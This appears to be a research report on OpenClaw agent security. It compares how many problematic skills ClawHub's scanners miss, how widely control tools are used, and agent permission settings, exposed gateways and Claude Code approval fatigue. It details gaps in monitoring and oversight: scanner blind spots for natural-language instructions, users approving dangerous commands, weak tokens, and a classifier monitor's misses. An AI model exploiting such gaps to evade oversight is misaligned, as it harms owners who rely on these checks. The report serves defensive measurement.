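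ClawHub has since added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent that looks for vulnerable patterns in a skill's instructions. It supplies evidence to ClawScan but can't block a skill by itself. A published flaw left A.I.G unable to inspect compiled Python files. According to OpenClaw's *Security audits*, ClawHub is rejecting any skill that contains such files until Tencent releases a fix.

Anyone can run ClawScan on their own computer, which makes ClawHub's verdicts easier to check than those of a closed service. The documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, describes a profile that matches ClawHub's production system. But the profile lists only SkillSpector and static analysis as scanners, so running it would not reproduce the evidence from VirusTotal or A.I.G.

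None of the three scanners that Koc and colleagues studied fully observes what an agent does when it uses a skill. Antivirus engines have little to examine in most skills, because only about a fifth include any file besides the main instructions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* reports that OpenClaw has acknowledged the limits of malware scanning, which is unlikely to detect harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

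### Scanners that disagree

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the three scanners' results for 67,453 skills. Only 468 (0.69%) were flagged by all three. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by just one.

ClawScan rated 25,504 skills (38% of the total) as suspicious and 206 as malicious. SkillSpector had flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the malicious ones. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different kinds of danger and that a registry should use several.

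This is plausible, but their data can't show which scanner was right. ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it gives its verdict, so when it agrees with a scanner, it may only have relied on that scanner's result. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that a language model produced the verdicts and plan to add human ones.

The scanners raise some false alarms. OpenClaw reported that in one month its team closed about 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanners had wrongly marked as suspicious. Appeals can't show how many dangerous skills the scanners missed, because nobody appeals a clean result.

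### A registry that outgrew its reviewers

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) supplies the missing comparison with human judgement. It also explains why ClawHub depends so heavily on scanners. The number of skills listed there rose 95% between March 20 and June 22, from 33,399 to 65,175. Of the skills listed in June, 63% were created in March and April.

Work on OpenClaw itself also grew, from 2,151 code changes in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, before falling to 7,124 in June. The creation of new skills had peaked in March.

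Most skills had no visible sign of user review. In June, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. The top tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. A comment or download doesn't show that anyone read the skill carefully, so these figures probably overstate how much review took place.

Many of the skills could do harm if they were malicious or badly written. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of 12 kinds of powerful action, such as running shell commands or using passwords. They found at least one in 85.06% of the skills and four or more in 25.25%. Signs of shell commands appeared in 58.08%, network access in 57.06%, and destructive actions in only 1.61%.

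These are loose measures. The search can count a web address as a sign of network access even if the skill only mentions it, and nobody has checked the results against human judgement. The measures show how common powerful features are in skills, but they are weak evidence of how many skills are dangerous.

Xiong and Zhang also found that none of the simple facts they tested about a skill, such as its downloads, stars or number of files, reliably predicted whether it would still be listed in July. More than 97% of the skills stayed listed, so there were few removals to predict, and a skill can stay listed without being safe. Still, the result is a reason not to base a trust score on popularity.

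### What the scanners miss

Xiong and Zhang examined three scanners: VirusTotal, a static analysis scanner and one based on a language model. All three gave a usable result for 61,990 skills. They disagreed on 23,702 of these (38%), with at least one scanner flagging the skill and at least one not flagging it. All three flagged only 446.

To find out which scanners were right, the researchers needed the exact files that the scanners had seen. The public archive of skills had gone offline during the study, so they relied on a copy from March 20. Only 276 skills matched that copy exactly and met their other conditions. They drew 180 of these: 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had.

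Two people with five and seven years of experience in software security independently judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results. They then discussed their disagreements and concluded that 69 skills deserved a flag and 111 didn't. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Missed per 100 problematic skills | False alarms per 100 acceptable skills | Share of flags that were correct |
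|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 39 | 19 | 67.40% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 75 | 15 | 50.74% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 78 | 5 | 74.84% |

Sensitivity is the share of problematic skills that a scanner flags. The best scanner would miss about 39 of every 100 problematic skills, and the worst about 78. Static analysis rarely flags an acceptable skill, but someone who installed every skill it didn't flag would install most of the problematic ones.

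Together, the three scanners caught about 65 out of 100 problematic skills, only four more than the language model alone. They also flagged about 31 out of 100 acceptable skills, compared with 19 for the language model. The estimate of 65 assumes that the pool held about 107 problematic skills in all, as the published rates imply, and that the scanners missed about 37 of them, because the reviewers judged 24.16% of the 154 unflagged skills to be problematic.

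Adding VirusTotal and static analysis revealed few additional problems and produced many more false alarms. This weakens the case that the scanners make up for one another's gaps, at least for the broad range of problems the reviewers considered.

The pool is too small and unusual for these rates to apply to ClawHub as a whole. It contains fewer than one in 200 of the skills that all three scanners covered, and leaves out every skill created or updated after March 20, on which the scanners might do better or worse. Even within the pool, the language model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the language model and the other two scanners, but it could explain the difference between VirusTotal and static analysis.

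The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, such as one about privacy, money or data integrity. A skill that sends invoices to an outside service without saying so could deserve a flag even if its author meant no harm, so the 39 to 78 missed skills can't all be assumed to be malware.

This definition lowers VirusTotal's measured sensitivity the most, because VirusTotal mainly looks for malware and the reviewers also looked for many other problems. Its sensitivity to malware alone could be far higher than 25%. But an owner who sees a clean VirusTotal result beside a skill may reasonably assume the skill is safe to install, and the broader definition is more useful for checking that assumption.

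## Download and star counts: how many people install control tools

OpenClaw has nearly 400,000 stars on GitHub. The most popular tool for controlling it has about 23,000, and some guard plugins have only a few downloads. This suggests that only a small minority of owners use separate control tools. These counts don't give the actual share, because neither a star nor a download corresponds to one person using a tool.

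### OpenClaw and 12 control tools

The table below includes both well-known and obscure tools, because either group alone would give a misleading picture of how popular control tools are. NVIDIA's NemoClaw and OpenShell, the sandbox that NemoClaw installs, have the most stars. Star History tracks them in *NVIDIA/NemoClaw* (2026) and *NVIDIA/OpenShell* (2026). The next two are scanners from security companies: Snyk's Agent Scan, covered in ecosyste.ms' *snyk/agent-scan* (2026), and Cisco's skill-scanner, covered in SourcePulse's *skill-scanner*. The figures for SecureClaw are from beam's *adversa-ai/secureclaw*, and those for SecLaw, a plugin that audits tool calls, are from ecosyste.ms' *DeePunk42/SecLaw* (2026).

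The other six tools have only download counts. pepy.tech's *clawmetry* (2026) covers a monitoring tool and its *bawbel-scanner* (2026) covers a skill scanner, both on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Pkg Stats' *openclawsec* (2026) covers an auditing tool on npm, and its *openclaw-guardian* (2026) and *clawguard-openclaw* (2026) cover two guard plugins there. Socket's *openguardrails-for-openclaw* lists a third plugin, which is no longer on npm. For OpenClaw, Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) gives recent star counts and Snyk's *openclaw* (2026) gives downloads as of April.

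| Project | Date (2026) | Stars | Downloads | Contributors | Last activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Nov 15 | 394,500 | 1.6 million a week (April) | 2,390 | Same day | Trendshift, Snyk |
| NemoClaw | Nov 3 | 22,900 | – | 186 | Same week | Star History |
| OpenShell | Aug 22 | 8,300 | – | 106 | Same week | Star History |
| Agent Scan | Late Aug | 2,958 | 196 a month (Homebrew only) | 19 | Aug 26 | ecosyste.ms |
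| Cisco skill-scanner | May | 1,724 | – | – | – | SourcePulse |
| SecureClaw | May | 341 | – | 2 | About two months earlier | beam |
| SecLaw | Early April | 8 | – | – | March 30 | ecosyste.ms |
| ClawMetry | Early Dec | – | 65,358 in 30 days | – | Dec 1 | pepy.tech |
| Bawbel scanner | After June 27 | – | 1,821 in 30 days | – | June 27 | pepy.tech |
| OpenClawSec | June | – | 140 (period not stated) | – | – | Pkg Stats |
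| OpenClaw Guardian | June | – | 59 (period not stated) | – | – | Pkg Stats |
| ClawGuard plugin | May | – | 8 (period not stated) | – | – | Pkg Stats |
| OpenGuardrails plugin | Undated | – | 0 a week | – | Removed from npm | Socket |

A dash means the source gives no figure, not that the figure is zero. The download counts cover different periods and registries, so ranking the tools by them would be unreliable.

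### The star ratio

OpenClaw had 372,800 stars on May 19, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), about 1,090 times as many as SecureClaw had that month. Using OpenClaw's April count of 353,842 instead gives a ratio of about 1,040. Neither ratio establishes that about one owner in a thousand uses SecureClaw.

The ratio of a control tool's stars to OpenClaw's varies widely by tool. NemoClaw had 20,195 stars in May, according to SourcePulse's *NemoClaw*, or one for every 18 that OpenClaw had. OpenShell had 5,615, according to SourcePulse's *OpenShell*, or one for every 66. In April, OpenClaw had more than 40,000 stars for each one that SecLaw had.

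None of these ratios is a usage rate. The SecureClaw ratio would equal the share of owners who use SecureClaw only if SecureClaw and OpenClaw had the same number of stars per user, which is unlikely. OpenClaw went viral in January, and *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was gaining 17,084 stars a day at its peak, many of them presumably from people who never installed it. People who star a security plugin were probably looking for one. If so, the ratio understates SecureClaw's use by an unknown amount.

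The stars on a control tool may also come from people who don't use OpenClaw. Snyk's repository for Agent Scan dates from April 2025, seven months before OpenClaw's first version, and the tool scans other agents too.

Stars also accumulate, since few people remove one when they stop using a program. New stars are a better sign of current interest, and by that measure the gap is narrower. In early November, NemoClaw was gaining 86 stars a week and OpenClaw about 600, or seven times as many. But NemoClaw now also runs other agents, such as Hermes, whose users may account for some of its new stars.

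### Stars without downloads, and downloads without stars

*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the popularity of 51 Python toolkits for building agents. These toolkits are for programmers and are neither personal agents nor tools for controlling them, but they show that star counts are a poor guide to downloads. The figures below are from April 2026, and the last column is the third divided by the second.

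| Toolkit | Stars | Downloads a month | Downloads per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's toolkit | 3,300 | 103.8 million | 31,000 |
| LangChain | 135,200 | 233.1 million | 1,700 |
| AutoGen | 57,500 | 1.4 million | 24 |
| MetaGPT | 67,500 | 42,000 | 0.6 |

Anthropic's toolkit had about 50,000 times as many downloads per star as MetaGPT. Huang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that researchers copy MetaGPT's code for experiments but rarely install the package, while other software downloads Anthropic's toolkit automatically as a component. Both explanations are plausible, and the second could also apply to OpenShell, since people who install NemoClaw get OpenShell with it and may never visit OpenShell's GitHub page.

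The same study found that no single measure captured every toolkit. GitHub counted no projects that depended on Google's toolkit, but a search of public code found it in about 4,900 files that list the packages a project needs. Such a search would work less well for controls on personal agents, because most owners have no reason to publish their setup.

### What a download counts

A registry counts a download each time a computer fetches a package. An owner who installs OpenClaw, updates it twice and then sets it up on a laptop can account for four downloads. Updates add a lot to the count because OpenClaw changes so often. *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026) counted 62 releases in 30 days. Li and colleagues put the number of running OpenClaw installations at more than 500,000 in April. If that is right, the 1.6 million weekly downloads amount to about three per installation. The weekly figure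 is a moving average, not the total for a particular week.

Automated systems also download packages. Many companies test their software by rebuilding it from scratch after every change, which can mean downloading the same package thousands of times. Amplifying's *npm downloads* (2026) describes a week in early May when daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell back. Amplifying attributes the spike to automated traffic around a release, since new users would not all have stopped downloading it within a week.

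Mirrors, which are copies of a registry, also add to download counts. According to PyPI Stats' *skill*, PyPI counts may include both mirrors and automated builds. These may explain much of ClawMetry's total, which is by far the largest of any control tool in the table. ClawMetry has more than 1,000 versions, and the most popular one accounted for only 1.0% of recent downloads. Mirrors that copy every version would produce this pattern, but so would real users if the developer released several versions a day. ClawMetry also monitors 32 kinds of agent, so even its real users may not have OpenClaw.

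Some counts are too low. In late April, Anthropic began recommending other ways to install Claude Code, and its weekly npm downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million. Amplifying attributes the drop to the change in installation method, not to a loss of users. Agent Scan's 196 downloads cover only Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, and leave out PyPI. The ClawGuard plugin's installation instructions use a different package name from the one with eight downloads, so that count may miss people who followed them.

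An install count can also measure something other than use of the tool it is named after. The skills.sh page *cisco-ai-defense/skill-scanner* shows 650 installs under the name of Cisco's scanner, but these are installs of 14 skills with names like `data-exfiltrator` and `jailbreak-override`, which appear to be samples for testing the scanner. Each skill has between 40 and 67 installs, so the total could come from a few dozen people who installed the whole set.

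Updates, automated builds and mirrors all inflate download counts, so a low count is more informative than a high one, as long as it covers the main way of installing the tool. OpenClaw Guardian's 59 downloads are good evidence that few people had installed it from npm by June, while ClawMetry's 65,358 downloads are weak evidence that many people use it.

### Controls without a count

The table omits the most widely installed controls, which are OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, approval prompts and audit command, because no registry counts them separately from OpenClaw itself. The sandbox usually needs Docker, but Docker's download count can't be used to estimate sandbox use because it includes everyone who uses Docker for something else.

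Some owners choose a different agent instead of adding a control. NanoClaw, which runs its agents in containers by default, had more than 28,000 stars in late April, according to Li and colleagues. That is more than NemoClaw had in November. NanoClaw also had 12,600 forks (copies of the code under other accounts), which is unusually high relative to its stars. Perhaps many owners copy NanoClaw to customise it, in which case the number of forks may be a better estimate of its users than the number of stars.

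Other tools need to run only once. According to Pkg Stats, one of several packages called ClawGuard has a `fix` command that turns on OpenClaw's sandbox for every session and disconnects the sandbox from the network. An owner could run the command, delete the package and keep the safer settings. An owner can also run OpenClawSec's scan without permanently installing the tool. This adds a download but gives no lasting protection unless the owner acts on the results.

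Many small tools also compete for the same owners. Adversa AI's co-founder Alex Polyakov told Help Net Security that most of the OpenClaw security tools he had seen "solve one piece of the problem". The Pkg Stats page for one little-known guard package compares it with three rivals, of which only OpenGuardrails is in the table above. Some tools even share a name. The plugin and the command-line tool are both called ClawGuard, and Pkg Stats' *@bitslabguard/claw-guard* (2026) describes a third package, a local guard for high-risk actions. A person searching for "ClawGuard" could easily read a review of one and install another.

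The download count for any one tool therefore understates how many owners have installed some kind of control, but adding the counts for all the tools would count anyone who tried several more than once. The small packages probably make little difference either way, since a hundred of them with 140 downloads each would total 14,000, less than 1% of OpenClaw's downloads in one week in April. Low demand for add-ons in general doesn't fully explain these low counts, since Snyk recorded about 60,000 weekly downloads in August for ClawHub's separate command-line program.

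### Keeping up with OpenClaw

An installed control tool may need maintenance to keep working. A guard plugin relies on OpenClaw's hooks and settings, and an update that changes either can break the plugin or leave it checking a setting that no longer has any effect. OpenClaw's developers merged 31,660 changes in the 61 days to November 15, or about 520 a day.

Unlike other small, finished tools, a security tool for a program that changes as fast as OpenClaw probably needs constant work. NVIDIA has many people to do that work, but SecureClaw had two contributors, and in May nobody had changed its code for about two months. OpenClawSec advertises checks for more than 60 known OpenClaw vulnerabilities, while Costa counted 550 advisories for OpenClaw in the first half of the year.

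Contributor counts should be treated as cautiously as download counts. In May, Star History listed 2,300 contributors for OpenClaw, while *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* listed 360. In April, Snyk listed none, which is plainly wrong. Star counts are much more consistent across sources. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 stars for late August, which fits the trackers' figures for May and November.

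### From counts to a share of owners

NemoClaw and a few scanners have drawn interest from thousands of people, but hardly anyone has installed several guard plugins from npm. Nothing in the figures suggests that most owners have added a separate control. We can't tell from them whether the share who have is 1% or 10%, or how many owners use the controls that come with OpenClaw.

Estimating the share of owners who use a control also requires a reliable count of owners. Besides the 500,000 running installations, Li and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly users in April. That is about six users per installation, which is hard to reconcile with a program designed mainly for one person. If 10,000 people used a particular control, they would be 2% of owners by the lower figure and 0.3% by the higher one.

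A better measurement would take a random sample of OpenClaw installations that had run in the past week and record which controls each one had loaded. This would estimate how many owners use controls, which star and download counts can't do. Updates and mirrors wouldn't affect the result, an owner with three guard plugins would count once, and built-in controls would be included. OpenClaw's audit command already checks many of the relevant settings, so the project could ask randomly selected owners to send in an anonymous summary. The result could be too low, because the owners who refuse might well be the cautious ones who are most likely to use controls.

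## Configuration files, internet scans and usage logs: which settings people run

Nobody has published a representative count of the settings OpenClaw owners use. The closest evidence comes from public configuration files for coding agents, internet scans for exposed OpenClaw gateways, and Anthropic's published figures on Claude Code. Together they suggest that many people give agents broad permissions and approve nearly everything the agents ask for. But only the scans cover OpenClaw, and they show very little about an owner's other settings.

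### Singapore's recommended settings

On May 14, 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary advice on running OpenClaw safely. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. The advice is useful for assessing the settings people choose because it is stricter than OpenClaw's own documentation, which treats unrestricted commands as a reasonable default for a single trusted owner.

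| IMDA's recommendation | Evidence on whether people follow it |
|---|---|
| Run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or separate cloud server | Internet scans, very indirectly |
| Require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Configuration files and usage logs, from coding agents only |
| Keep untrusted people from giving the agent instructions | Internet scans, in part |
| Send outgoing connections through a proxy that enforces rules | None of the three kinds |
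| Keep logs in a folder that survives a restart | None of the three kinds |
| Install updates promptly | Internet scans, when they can read the version |

IMDA also warns that a container alone may not isolate the agent well enough. It says network rules, logging and any emergency stop should be kept where the agent can't change them, and it advises owners to test their controls by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do.

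IMDA advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It acknowledges the trade-off, since this would rule out much of what people want from a personal assistant. It asks that owners accept the extra risk deliberately, not by overlooking a default. Configuration files and scans can't show whether an owner chose a setting or overlooked it.

### Three studies of public files

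The security company UpGuard (2026) published the first of three studies of public configuration files on January 16. It collected 18,470 files from GitHub in which developers had set permissions for Claude Code. An "allow" rule lets the agent run matching commands without asking the user, an "ask" rule requires the user's approval, and a "deny" rule blocks the commands.

Of these files, 22.2% allowed any use of `rm`, the command that deletes files. 21.3% let the agent use `curl` to download from or upload to any address, 19.7% let it upload code with `git push`, and 14.5% let it run any Python script. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule.

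A rule that permits every deletion goes against IMDA's advice, at least if the agent can reach anything important. But the developers may not have written these rules. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule, and UpGuard notes that the proposed rule can cover the command with any arguments. A developer tired of approving the removal of temporary files could accept a rule that allows deletions anywhere on the disk.

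Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, got a much lower figure. They scanned 2,660 "setups", their term for public repositories that combine at least two kinds of agent configuration, such as skills and settings. In 67 of them (2.5%), they found a broad execution grant, a rule that lets the agent run any shell command or gives it broad use of a program that can run other code, such as Python.

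The third study, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026), searched 6,145 agent configuration files for declared permission limits and found them in 31 (0.5%). In the same collection of repositories, 33.4% of GitHub Actions workflows declared limits. These workflows are files that tell GitHub to run jobs automatically, such as testing new code.

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
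|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | Files that allow any `rm` command | 18,470 local settings files | 22.2% |
| UpGuard | Files that allow any Python script | 18,470 local settings files | 14.5% |
| Kapner and colleagues | Setups with a broad execution grant | 2,660 setups | 2.5% |
| Kapner and colleagues | The same setups | 533 setups with settings or hooks | 12.6% |
| Madatha | Agent files that declare permission limits | 6,145 agent files | 0.5% |
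| Madatha | Workflows that declare permission limits | 24,436 workflow files | 33.4% |

### Why the rates differ

UpGuard's 22.2% and Kapner and colleagues' 2.5% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Kapner and colleagues' category excludes `rm`, which deletes files and can't run other programs. UpGuard's figure for Python is a closer match.

The denominators also differ. Every file in UpGuard's study was a settings file, but 2,127 of the 2,660 setups had no settings or hooks and so could not contain a grant of this kind. Among the other 533, the rate was 12.6%, close to UpGuard's 14.5% for Python. Both figures are probably too low as estimates of the share of permission lists that let an agent run arbitrary code, because UpGuard's excludes files that allow other languages but not Python, and some of the 533 setups may have hooks but no permission list.

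The two studies have different selection biases. UpGuard collected files that developers normally keep out of shared repositories. The people who published theirs may be less careful than most, or may have seen nothing sensitive in them. The files also exist mainly because someone saved a permission, so a developer who answered every prompt by hand might not have one. Kapner and colleagues found repositories through GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which over-represent people who advertise their setups and expect others to read them. They also excluded repositories whose only agent configuration was a settings file.

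None of the studies counts people. UpGuard describes its 4,101 files with the `rm` rule as 4,101 users, but a developer with five projects could account for five files. A single popular template can also be counted many times. Madatha found that about 10% of configuration files, including workflows, were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, even after adjusting for GitHub forks.

Madatha's comparison with workflows is the weakest of the three results. Workflows have a standard place to declare permissions, while many agent files are plain instructions without one. Madatha also calls the parser that searched for declarations fragile, excluded six false matches by hand and describes the result as only indicative. The parser counted only 28 of the 5,441 Claude files as declaring limits, although UpGuard found many Claude permission lists on GitHub, so it may have missed that format.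 Madatha was also proposing a product, Rel(AI)Build, to fill the gap that the study measured.

The studies classify permission lists differently. Madatha counted a declared list of allowed tools as a limit, while UpGuard counted broad entries in such lists as risks. A file that allows only `rm` and Python could therefore count as a limit in the first study and a risk in the second.

The effect of a missing rule also depends on the tool's defaults. When UpGuard and Madatha collected their files, Claude Code usually asked for approval before running a risky command, even if the user had set nothing up. OpenClaw doesn't ask by default. Finding restrictions in only 0.5% of files is therefore much less alarming for Claude Code than it would be for OpenClaw. OpenClaw owners have good reason not to publish their files, since the same folder holds their passwords and keys.

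### An error that the audit shared

Kapner and colleagues checked their scanner more carefully than most, but still found a mistake that their checks had missed. The scanner treated permission for any `find` command, which searches for files, as permission to run anything, because the command's `-exec` option runs another program on each result.

To audit the scanner, the team wrote a second program that downloaded the same versions of the flagged repositories again and applied the rules separately. Across the wider audit, it confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings for which it reached a result. Its results for `find` also matched the scanner's.

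Both were wrong. According to Claude Code's documentation, a general permission for `find` does not cover `-exec` or `-delete`, so the user still gets a prompt for those. The researchers noticed this during a review and removed 62 findings, 36 from settings and 26 from skills. Judging by their published counts, setups with a broad execution grant fell from 83 to 67, so nearly a fifth of the original 83 were mistaken.

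The audit could show that the scanner applied the team's rules consistently, but not that the rules were right, because the same people had written both programs with the same misunderstanding of Claude Code. Having another research team write the second program might have helped, but only if that team had read the documentation or tried the command.

UpGuard made the same assumption about `find`, which appeared in 29.0% of the files it studied and which it described as dangerous because of `-exec`. That figure now looks like a poor measure of risk. This is somewhat uncertain, because Kapner and colleagues used documentation from September and Claude Code may have behaved differently in January.

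Other settings are just as easy to misread. In Claude Code, `dontAsk` sounds like auto-approve but refuses any action that would need approval. `bypassPermissions` skips the prompts, but since version 2.1.257 it has had no effect in a project's own settings files. A study that counted either setting by name could wrongly label many projects unsafe. Kapner and colleagues left both out of their main figures. They have not exhaustively tested the remaining permission patterns, and they did not measure how many broad grants the scanner missed.

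### Counting exposed gateways

Internet scans can count OpenClaw installations without relying on published configuration files. A scanning company contacts public internet addresses and looks for a recognisable response, such as the title of the gateway's control panel, which is the web page where an owner chats with the agent and changes its settings.

Censys, one such company, searched for the project's two earlier names and found 21,639 exposed instances on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. The search, given in full in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, did not include the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted only the day before, so it could have missed the newest installations.

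Another company, Bitsight, scanned the whole internet every day from January 27 to February 8 and found a cumulative total of more than 30,000 distinct instances. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, notes that people were constantly starting and stopping installations, so fewer than 30,000 may have been online on any one day. The scan covered only OpenClaw's default port (the numbered channel on which a program listens for connections), so it would have missed anyone who had changed the port.

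Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a higher count from a third company, SecurityScorecard, which found 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses. The number of addresses is almost 30% lower because several instances can share one.

CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys data showed 63,070 live instances by March 31, and that exposure had "fallen sharply" since a peak in February. That peak must come from another source or method, since 63,070 is higher than any of the three earlier counts.

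The newest count is more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels. It comes from Censys's annual report, published in October, as cited in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). Censys's overall figures are from July, so this one probably is too.

| Date (2026) | Scanner | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Control panels under the two earlier names |
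| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances seen on any day |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 addresses |
| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 | Live instances that answered that day |
| Probably July | Censys | More than 54,000 | Control panels |

Exposure clearly grew between January and the spring. Whether it fell after March is less certain, because the last two counts may use different methods, and a change in method can easily produce a difference of this size. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses with exposed AI tools in October 2025. The final report put that month's figure at 164,088, about 10% lower, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026).

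The newest count is about 11% of the 500,000 running installations that Li and colleagues estimated for April. If both figures are roughly right, most owners do not expose their gateways. But the 500,000 figure is a rough estimate and comes from a different month than the count.

### Why owners expose a gateway

SecurityScorecard and Censys disagree about whether OpenClaw accepts outside connections by default. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's finding that it does. Censys says it accepts only local connections, which is true of an ordinary installation but not of the project's container images.

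Cruz reports that in early February many owners wanted to reach their agent from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and chose the setup option that accepts connections from other machines. The control panel then would not work over an unencrypted connection. The error message recommended a secure private network but also named a setting that let owners continue without one. Some owners changed the setting. Others put a second web server in front of OpenClaw, which could leave the control panel open to anyone.

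Security often fails because the safe method takes more effort. Here, an owner who wants to use the agent on a phone can spend an evening learning the safe method or write a single line to do it unsafely. Online influencers were recommending rented servers at the time, and some of them also warned viewers that the agent had no guardrails.

### What an exposed address reveals

An exposed address means that strangers can reach the gateway, but not necessarily that they can get in. Most of the instances that Censys found in January required a token, a kind of password. But Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept a token that was just the letter "a", and that some people were still installing older versions that could run without authentication. A scan that stops at the login page can't distinguish a strong token from a weak one.

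Scans reveal even less about the controls behind the login. Whether or not a gateway appears in a scan, its owner might run every command in a sandbox and approve each one by hand, or might let the agent do anything on a laptop that holds tax records. Scans also miss owners who connect through a private tunnel, as many reportedly do, according to Censys. Those owners have followed good advice about access, so the visible gateways probably overrepresent careless owners.

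An address may not even correspond to an owner. It could be an experiment that someone forgot to switch off, or a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cruz quotes one group whose decoy received its first probes within minutes.

Some scans can read the software version, which helps show whether owners install updates, as IMDA recommends. SecurityScorecard reported that only a minority of exposed instances ran the latest release, but the program has published as many as 62 releases in a month, so even owners who update regularly can be behind. SecurityScorecard also classified 63% of deployments as exploitable, and SiliconANGLE reported that 12,812 were open to remote takeover. That number is 63% of about 20,300 instances but only 32% of 40,214. The percentage may therefore come from an earlier, smaller count and shouldn't be applied to the larger one.

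In the March data, about half of the machines with a live OpenClaw instance also ran a web server, according to CyberDesserts. Some of these servers may serve only OpenClaw's own pages. Others are probably general-purpose servers that do other work, which would leave OpenClaw less isolated than on the dedicated machine that IMDA recommends.

### What Claude Code users approve

Usage logs can show how people respond to permission prompts, which configuration files and internet scans can't, but the makers of open-source agents publish very little log data. The best figures are for Claude Code, a commercial product whose users are mostly programmers. Anthropic released them to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts.

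Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which allow nearly as much. 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

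These rates are far higher than those in the public files, partly because they count users, so someone with ten projects is included if only one of them has a broad rule. The share of users with a rule was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If it had grown at that pace since January, it would have been between 25% and 30% when UpGuard published its study.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of whole sessions. New users let Claude Code act with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. That share is close to the 25% of sessions that began without approval prompts, but the two figures measure different things, since a session can start with prompts on and have none by the end.

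### Does a 97% approval rate mean people aren't reading?

The approval rate alone doesn't establish that many users click through prompts by reflex, though Anthropic treats it as a sign that they do. If 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a careful reader should approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate would be slightly too low.

The better evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

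This is strong evidence of prompt fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after too many requests. It probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the testers had no files of their own at risk and people paid to finish a task may hurry. The decline over a session could also partly reflect which testers were left, since those who had answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Even so, if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

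Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had stopped. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would interrupt ordinary work.

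Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People working on important systems may have kept manual approval because more could go wrong.

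Users are more critical of some requests than others, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A rejection may only mean that the user wants a different design, so the rate doesn't measure caution, but it does show that people read some of what the agent presents. Plans appear less often than prompts and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. IMDA similarly recommends that when an owner asks OpenClaw to clean up a folder, the agent show a preview and wait before deleting anything.

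The results show a weakness in IMDA's standard. A user who approves every prompt without reading it seems to meet the recommendation, because a person has approved every action, while a user in auto mode does not, even though the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands. IMDA does ask for oversight to be "meaningful", but researchers can't tell from settings alone whether it is.

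### From Claude Code to OpenClaw

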